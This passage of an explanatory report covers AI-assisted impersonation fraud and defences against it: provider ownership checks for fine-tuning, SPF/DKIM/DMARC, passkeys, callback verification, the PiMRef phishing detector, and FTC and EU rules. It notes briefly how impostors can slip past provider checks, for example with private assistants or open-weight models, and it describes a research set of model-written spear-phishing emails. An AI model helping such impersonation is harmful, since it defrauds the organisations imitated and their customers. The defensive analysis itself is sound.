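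That last option makes sense for a library whose half-finished assistant has failed a check. It also means that the review does little against impersonation by letter, because an impostor can keep the assistant private, as the BBC did with its own, and still send out the letters it writes.

According to OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs*, people with personal accounts, including paid ones, can no longer create custom GPTs, although they can still use and edit existing ones. A reporter with a £20 subscription therefore could not build Crafty Emails today. The reporter could still paste the same instructions into an ordinary chat, where a current model might or might not refuse them.

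OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. According to its *Appealing a GPT restricted from sharing*, affected business workspaces lost the ability to create them on 26 October 2026, and most will lose their existing ones on 11 December, though some have until February 2027. OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ* adds that the change will reach every type of ChatGPT account, though the dates may vary. Google will begin retiring its equivalent, called Gems, in March 2027, according to Comms With AI's *Custom GPTs and Gems to Skills*.

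OpenAI is moving its customers to plugins, which combine reusable instructions, reference files and connections to other software. An impostor could store the same style guide in a plugin. The connections may matter more, because an assistant with access to an email account can send a letter as well as write it. This gives the provider another reason to check the plugin and more activity to monitor.

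### Could providers ask for proof of ownership?

A provider could ask customers to prove that they own the name they want to write under. The technology to do this already exists for web domains, the names that follow the @ in an organisation's email addresses. The provider gives the customer a random code to publish in the domain's public settings, known as DNS records, which only someone who controls the domain can change. The provider then checks that the code is there.

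OpenAI's *Domain verification* describes how OpenAI confirms the website on a builder's public profile. This can take up to a day because changes to DNS records spread slowly across the internet. People with personal accounts can verify themselves with billing details instead, which identify who is paying but don't show whether that person is allowed to write on behalf of an organisation such as a bank.

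For fine-tuning, the provider's software would look for the organisation named in the training data and ask the customer to prove control of that organisation's domain. Unlike tests of the data or the model, this check can normally distinguish a bank from an impostor who submits the same 300 letters as training data. The provider would have to require the bank's real domain, since anybody can buy and verify a similar one.

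The main difficulty is that many honest customers do not own the name either. A design agency may write a council's leaflets, and a software company may tune models for forty libraries. On OpenAI's forum, a developer, Palmer, asked how to prove that a famous friend had authorised a custom GPT using the friend's name. The profile showed the domain of Palmer's own company, so a simple ownership check would have produced the wrong result. The same procedure could work in these cases if the client published the code on the agency's behalf.

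Several banks may share a name, and letters also mention organisations other than the sender, so the software would have to work out which one sent the letter. A small charity may have no domain. A branch library usually uses the council's domain, so its clerk would have to ask the council's IT department to change the settings, which could take longer than the fine-tuning.

The invented example gives a rough idea of the workload. Suppose 2,000 of the 10,000 jobs contain letters in an organisation's name, including all 10 malicious ones, and 90% of the honest customers can verify the domain. About 199 honest customers and up to 10 impostors would fail. If all 10 impostors fail, reviewers would have about 209 cases instead of 509, and nearly 5% of them would be malicious instead of 1.8%.

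These cases would also be easier to settle than files that software flags as suspicious, which a reviewer can only reread. If a customer can't verify a bank's domain, the reviewer can call the bank on its published number and ask whether it knows about the job. If it doesn't, the call also alerts the bank that somebody is collecting its letters.

A provider could introduce ownership checks first for the organisations that fraudsters most often imitate, such as banks, tax offices and the police. These organisations nearly always have a domain and somebody who can change its settings, so few honest customers would fail the check. Nobody has published a trial of ownership checks for fine-tuning, so the burden they would impose is unknown.

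Requiring proof of ownership would not stop an intruder in the bank's own account or anyone using an open-weight model. The requirement would also be hard to extend to ordinary prompting, because there is no training job to delay while the customer gets the proof, and office workers routinely paste other organisations' letters into chat windows, usually because they have to answer them.

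## What protects an organisation when the imitation reads as genuine?

An organisation should assume that some fake letters will read exactly like real ones. Detectors missed nearly all the text from models fine-tuned on novelists' work, and a provider's checks can't stop someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer. The defences that still work check things other than the wording: which domain sent a message, which website a login page belongs to, or whether a supplier really has a new bank account.

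In an invented example, a town library owes £18,400 for new shelving and receives an email that appears to come from the shelving company, with the invoice attached. The layout, tone and order number are correct, but the bank account belongs to a fraudster.

### How email authentication works

Email was designed to let senders put any address in the "From" line. Three checks now make this harder, and all of them rely on a domain's DNS records, which only its owner can change.

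The first check is SPF (Sender Policy Framework). The shelving company publishes a list of the servers that may send its email. When a message arrives, the library's mail server looks up the list for the sender's domain and checks whether the message came from a server on it. But SPF takes that domain from a return address that mail servers exchange, which the reader doesn't normally see and which can differ from the "From" line. A fraudster could therefore pass SPF with one domain while displaying another.

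DKIM (DomainKeys Identified Mail) adds a digital signature to a message. The company's server computes a short code from the message's body and some of its headers, then signs the code with a private key. The library's server checks the signature with a public key from the company's DNS records. If anybody changes the account number in transit, the code no longer matches and the check fails. DKIM does not require the signing domain to match the one in the "From" line either.

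DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance) closes this gap. A message passes only if it passes SPF or DKIM for a domain that matches the one the reader sees. The domain's owner also publishes a preference for whether messages that fail should be delivered anyway, treated as suspicious or rejected. An owner who chooses delivery can still receive reports of forgeries, but the forgeries keep arriving.

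The current version of DMARC, set out in Herr (2026), *Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, dates from May 2026 and replaced a specification from 2015. SIDN's *DMARC is now a formal internet standard for e-mail security* describes the changes as mainly clarifications and refinements. EmailLabs, an email company, says that if a failed message came by an indirect route, receiving servers should now normally treat it as suspicious instead of rejecting it. A mailing list, for example, sends messages on from its own server and may add a footer, so a genuine message can fail both SPF and DKIM.

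A DMARC pass proves that the domain's owner authorised either the server that sent the message or the signature it carries. It doesn't prove who typed the message, or that the domain belongs to the organisation the reader has in mind. A fraudster who registers a domain that looks like the shelving company's can set up all three checks for it correctly. If the fraudster has broken into the company's real email account, the message passes because it comes from the company's own domain.

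Most phishing now falls outside what these checks cover. In *PiMRef*, Liu, Teoh and colleagues (2025) found that only 10% of the emails in PhishPot, an open collection of phishing emails, forged the sender's address. The other 90% came from accounts or domains the attackers controlled. Part of the reason is probably that authentication blocks forgeries before they reach anyone who could add them to a collection, and an organisation that dropped DMARC would make forging its address easy again.

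### Logins that a fake website cannot collect

Some fraudsters try to steal a supplier's email login before asking for a payment, so that they can send the invoice from the supplier's real address. Passkeys protect against this even when the phishing message is a perfect imitation.

When an employee creates a passkey, the device generates two linked keys. It gives the public key to the website and keeps the private one. At each login the website sends a random number, the device signs it, and the website checks the signature. The browser offers the passkey only to the domain it was created for, so it offers nothing to a lookalike site, even one that fools the employee.

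A password has no such protection because it works wherever somebody types it. A six-digit code from a phone has the same weakness, because the owner of a fake site can pass it on to the real site within seconds.

Passkeys don't stop malware from stealing the session token of somebody who has already logged in, or a help desk from resetting an account for a caller who sounds convincing. If the website still accepts a password as an alternative, the fraudster can ask for that instead. Passkeys also don't protect against a message that asks for money and needs no login.

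### Confirming a change through a second channel

Before paying into a new account, the library's clerk can phone the shelving company and ask whether its bank details have changed. The clerk has to take the number from the library's own records, because a fraudster may answer the one on the invoice. Replying to the email carries the same risk, since the reply may go to the fraudster.

The clerk should call to confirm every change of bank details, including those that look normal. If staff call only when something seems odd, a good imitation won't prompt a call.

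Calling to confirm changes of bank details costs little compared with the losses it can prevent. The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026) says the FBI received 24,768 complaints in 2025 about business email compromise, in which fraudsters use a hacked or imitated business account to obtain payments. Reported losses were about $3.05 billion, an average of roughly $123,000 per complaint. If a council handles 200 changes of bank details a year, and each call takes ten minutes of a clerk's time at $30 an hour, the calls cost $1,000 a year. They would pay for themselves by preventing one average loss every 120 years. A few enormous frauds probably inflate the average, but the calls would still be worthwhile if the typical loss were a tenth as large.

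Calling the number on file to confirm new payment details fails when a hurried clerk skips the call or somebody has already changed the number. Requiring a second person to approve the new details helps with both problems, provided that person checks the record of the call as well as the invoice.

The library's borrowers also receive letters in its name, and few will phone to check a notice about a £3 charge. The library can make its real notices easier to verify by showing every charge in the borrower's online account and asking borrowers to go there themselves instead of following a link.

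### One false invoice, sent four ways

The same invoice can reach the clerk by several routes, and the controls stop different ones.

| How the fraudster sends it | Email authentication | Passkeys | Call to a known number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forges the supplier's exact address | Stops it, if the supplier asks for rejection and the library's server complies | No effect | Stops the payment |
| Uses a lookalike domain | Passes | No effect | Stops the payment |
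| Sends it from the supplier's hacked account | Passes | Might have prevented the break-in, if the supplier used them | Stops the payment |
| Has the library manager's hacked account tell the clerk to pay | Passes | Might have prevented the break-in, if the library used them | Stops the payment, if the clerk calls the supplier |

The first route depends on the shelving company, which decides what DMARC preference to publish for its own domain. The library can only choose whether to follow it. Likewise, the library can give all its staff passkeys and still receive a false invoice from the account of a supplier that uses a weak password.

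A clerk who relies on judgement is most at risk from a request sent from the manager's hacked account. In the experiment by Bethany and colleagues, more than a fifth of staff clicked on an email that seemed to come from their supervisor. Calling the supplier still works here because the call doesn't have to involve the manager. It works only if managers cannot waive the call, so the library's rule must apply to them too.

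### Checking who a message claims to be from

PiMRef is a detector that checks whether an email's claim about its sender is true, regardless of how well the email is written. Liu and colleagues released it in July 2025 and presented a revised version at a security conference in November 2026.

The program works in three steps. A small language model reads the email and marks any words that identify the sender, such as "PayPal" or "your IT department". The program then looks up the email domains that belong to that organisation. Finally, it checks whether the email asks the recipient to do something, such as follow a link or reply. If $d$ is the domain that sent the email and $D$ is the set of domains that belong to the claimed sender, the program raises an alarm when

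$$d \notin D \quad \text{and the email asks for an action}$$

If the email claims to come from a colleague, the program checks whether the sender and recipient share a domain. When the researchers removed this check, the share of phishing emails the program caught fell from 91% to 65%. When they removed the program's requirement that the email ask for an action, false alarms rose from 1.2% to 13.8% of genuine emails.

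A closer imitation does not help the fraudster much against this rule. The email has to name the organisation to use its reputation, and the program needs that name. A fraudster can be vague about who is writing, but then the email is less convincing.

The researchers tested PiMRef on old and new phishing emails, including a set called SpearMail. To create SpearMail, they had a model write emails tailored to 681 researchers, in the names of 5,680 real organisations. They did not send the emails to those 681 people.

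| Emails | Number | Flagged by PiMRef |
|---|---|---|
| Phishing, 2015–2023 | 2,053 | 91.2% |
| Phishing from PhishPot, 2023–2024 | 794 | 93.1% |
| SpearMail | 14,672 | 86.4% |
| Phishing caught by a university's filter, 2024–2026 | 1,868 | 80.5% |
| Genuine, main test | 2,103 | 1.2% |
| Genuine, larger collection | 90,155 | 0.28% |

PiMRef's false-alarm rate was 1.19% in the paper's results. The abstract gives 0.81%, but the results list that as the rate for SpamAssassin, a widely used filter, in the same test. SpamAssassin caught only 22 of the 14,672 SpearMail emails, and RSpamd, another common filter, caught 42. One version of HelpHed, a research detector, caught 96% of them but also flagged 15% of genuine emails.

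Much of the larger collection of genuine email dates from the 2000s. Organisations now often send newsletters and invoices through outside companies, and these are the main kind of genuine message that PiMRef wrongly flags. One false alarm was a real newsletter from the US tax authority, sent through a mailing service that many government agencies use. A town library that sends its notices through a similar service could have the same problem. The false alarms are easy to reduce, though, because ten senders accounted for 216 of the 250, and an administrator could approve those senders' addresses individually.

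Liu and colleagues also ran PiMRef on the current email of three volunteers, who received 87 simulated phishing messages among 9,369 emails. PiMRef caught all 87, while the university's own filter caught three. The reported precision of 90.29% corresponds to 93 correct alarms and 10 false ones, or about one false alarm for every 900 genuine emails. This is encouraging, but the test covered only three people at one institution, and most of the phishing came from the same procedure that produced SpearMail.

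PiMRef would probably miss the shelving invoice at first if it came from a lookalike domain. The program started with the domains of 3,650 organisations, and a small supplier is unlikely to be among them. It can search the web for a new organisation's domains, but this takes about seven minutes and happens after the email has arrived. The library could solve this by loading its suppliers' domains from its accounts system. The program would still raise no alarm if the invoice came from the supplier's hacked account, because the email's claim about its sender would be true.

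### Are behavioural warning signs disappearing?

Many filters look for unusual behaviour, such as a new sender, odd timing, awkward language or a request that doesn't fit the conversation. The security company Proofpoint argues that these signs are fading because AI lets attackers make each message look normal. The Hacker News describes Proofpoint's main example, an attacker who contacted more than 30 estate agents at one company. Each agent received an enquiry about a different property, in different words and from a different account, but every conversation ended with a request to join a video meeting.

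The example supports only part of Proofpoint's argument. The filters had no repeated text to match and no sender history to compare against. But one enquiry arrived at 2:58 in the morning and turned into an "immediate" meeting request 13 minutes later, which is odd behaviour. The article also cites FBI figures of more than 22,000 complaints involving AI in 2025, with losses of nearly $900 million, but a total for one year can't show that filters are getting worse.

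Proofpoint recommends analysing what the sender of a message wants the recipient to do, and it sells a product that does this. The article gives no test of that product comparable to the one for PiMRef. PiMRef's developers tested it themselves, but they published its code and error rates, so others can check the results.

The two approaches would probably catch different attacks. The first emails to the estate agents seem not to have claimed to come from any organisation, so PiMRef would have had nothing to check. A system that compares requests across all the agents' inboxes might have detected that 30 strangers were asking for the same thing. A single false invoice creates no such pattern, and its request for payment doesn't stand out because every real invoice contains one.

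### Does training staff help?

The best recent evidence suggests that ordinary training helps very little. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025) sent ten rounds of simulated phishing over eight months to more than 19,500 employees of a large Californian healthcare organisation. They randomly assigned staff either to no training or to one of several kinds that appeared when somebody fell for a message. Trained staff fell for the simulated phishing only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained staff. Staff who had taken the annual security course recently did no better than those who had taken it long before.

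The effect may have been small partly because most people closed the training page within a minute. A longer course with more committed staff might do better, but an organisation can't count on having either.

Czybik and colleagues recommend adding personalised phishing to awareness training, so that staff learn to expect more than a crude password notice. That seems sensible, but their experiment measured how often people clicked and did not test whether such training would change that.

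Helping people while they are judging an email may work better than training them months earlier. Liu and colleagues asked 20 volunteers to judge ten emails, half of them phishing. The ten volunteers who saw PiMRef's explanations were significantly more accurate and about 13 seconds faster per email. But all the phishing emails were invitations to conferences or journals, and all the genuine ones were security notices, so a volunteer who noticed this could have answered correctly without understanding the explanations. All the volunteers also had a background in computing.

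Training can still be worthwhile if it teaches procedures. A clerk doesn't need to recognise a false invoice to follow a rule to phone the supplier. Staff who quickly report a suspicious message also help colleagues, because the IT department can then remove it from other inboxes.

### Publishing less

Czybik and colleagues also advise organisations to limit the public information that someone can link to an email address. Their system could not personalise a message when a search for the recipient's address found nothing about them.

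Advice to publish less about staff works best when it removes the link between a person's name and their email address. Staff with short public profiles clicked more often than those with long ones, so trimming a profile might achieve nothing. A library could instead keep its staff page, so that borrowers still know whom to ask for, but replace individual addresses with a contact form. The protection would be partial, because many organisations build addresses from names in a predictable way and an attacker could guess them.

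The library can't realistically hide its writing style, because it sends notices to thousands of borrowers and anyone can get one by returning a book late. The library can more easily withhold details that a fraudster needs and the public doesn't, such as which clerk approves invoices and how large a payment can be before a second person has to sign.

The law limits what some organisations can keep secret. Councils in England must publish their payments above £500, including the name of the recipient, so that residents can see how their money is spent. A fraudster can use the same list to find out who supplies a council's shelving. The council would do better to accept that its suppliers are public knowledge and phone a supplier before changing its bank details.

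### The US rule on impersonation

Since April 2024, the US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) *Trade Regulation Rule on Impersonation of Government and Businesses* (2024) has prohibited impersonating government bodies, businesses, and their officials or agents. NAHB (2024), the American home builders' association, explains that the rule covers the misuse of logos, lookalike email addresses and websites, and false claims of affiliation. The FTC can sue in federal court to make fraudsters return the money. It can also seek civil penalties, according to Mondaq's *FTC's New Impersonation Rule Takes Effect Today*.

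The FTC's impersonation rule applies however the impostor produced the letter, so a fraudster who fine-tuned a model is treated the same as one who copied a template by hand. By late October 2026, the FTC had secured more than $80 million for consumers since the rule took effect and had removed 19 websites that posed as the FTC, according to Newsroom America's *FTC Removes 19 Imposter Websites and Secures Over $80 Million* (2026). The $80 million, secured over two and a half years, is only about 2% of the $3.5 billion that people reported losing to impostor scams in 2025 alone (FTC, 2026). Some of those scams involved impostors whom the rule doesn't cover, such as people posing as a relative.

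In 2024 the FTC also proposed making suppliers liable if they knew, or had reason to know, that a customer would use their goods or services for illegal impersonation. Legal Dive reported that this could include companies whose AI tools fraudsters used.

A notice in the Federal Register (2024) records technology groups' objections. The Consumer Technology Association and others asked whether suppliers would have to police misuse, what that would cost, and whether it would discourage useful products. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz disputed the "reason to know" standard, under which a company could be liable for something it did not know about. The Abundance Institute, a pro-technology non-profit, argued that the FTC had not identified any case of a supplier passing on a false statement.

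The standard would have been hard to apply to fine-tuning, because a bank and an impostor can upload the same letters. A court might have decided that such a file gave the provider reason to ask questions, or that it looked like ordinary business. Providers would have had a strong incentive to introduce ownership checks before a court ruled.

The FTC announced in December 2024 that it would not proceed with the supplier provision "at this time". Suppliers could still face action, because the FTC had argued that its founding statute already forbids providing the means for this kind of deception, but the provision would have given it a more specific rule to enforce. The FTC held a hearing in January 2025 on a ban on impersonating individuals. The rule's title still mentions only government and businesses, which suggests that the FTC has not adopted that ban either.

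In September 2026 the FTC asked for public comment on whether to update the rule or take other action against a different kind of intermediary, online platforms whose advertising systems may spread impersonation scams. Newsroom America's *FTC Seeks Public Comment on Updating Impersonation Rule to Address Platforms' Role* (2026) reports that the FTC had not yet proposed specific changes. The announcement concerns how platforms optimise advertisements, so it would not cover a company that hosts a fine-tuned model.

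### What the EU asks of people who modify a model

The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, give information to businesses that build on the models, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could enforce these duties with fines.

Someone who modifies a model can become a provider too, with duties limited to the modification. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, this generally happens when the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

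Fine-tuning for style is far below this threshold. Meta trained its 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model on about 15 trillion tokens. The library's 300 notices contain about 80,000 tokens, so training on them five times would process 400,000. The computing power needed is roughly proportional to the number of tokens, so the library would use about one 37-millionth of what Meta used. It would have to train on about 5 trillion tokens to reach a third.

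The threshold spares small businesses and libraries a lot of paperwork. It also exempts an impostor who fine-tunes the same model on a bank's letters from a model provider's duties, although using those letters to defraud people would still be a crime.
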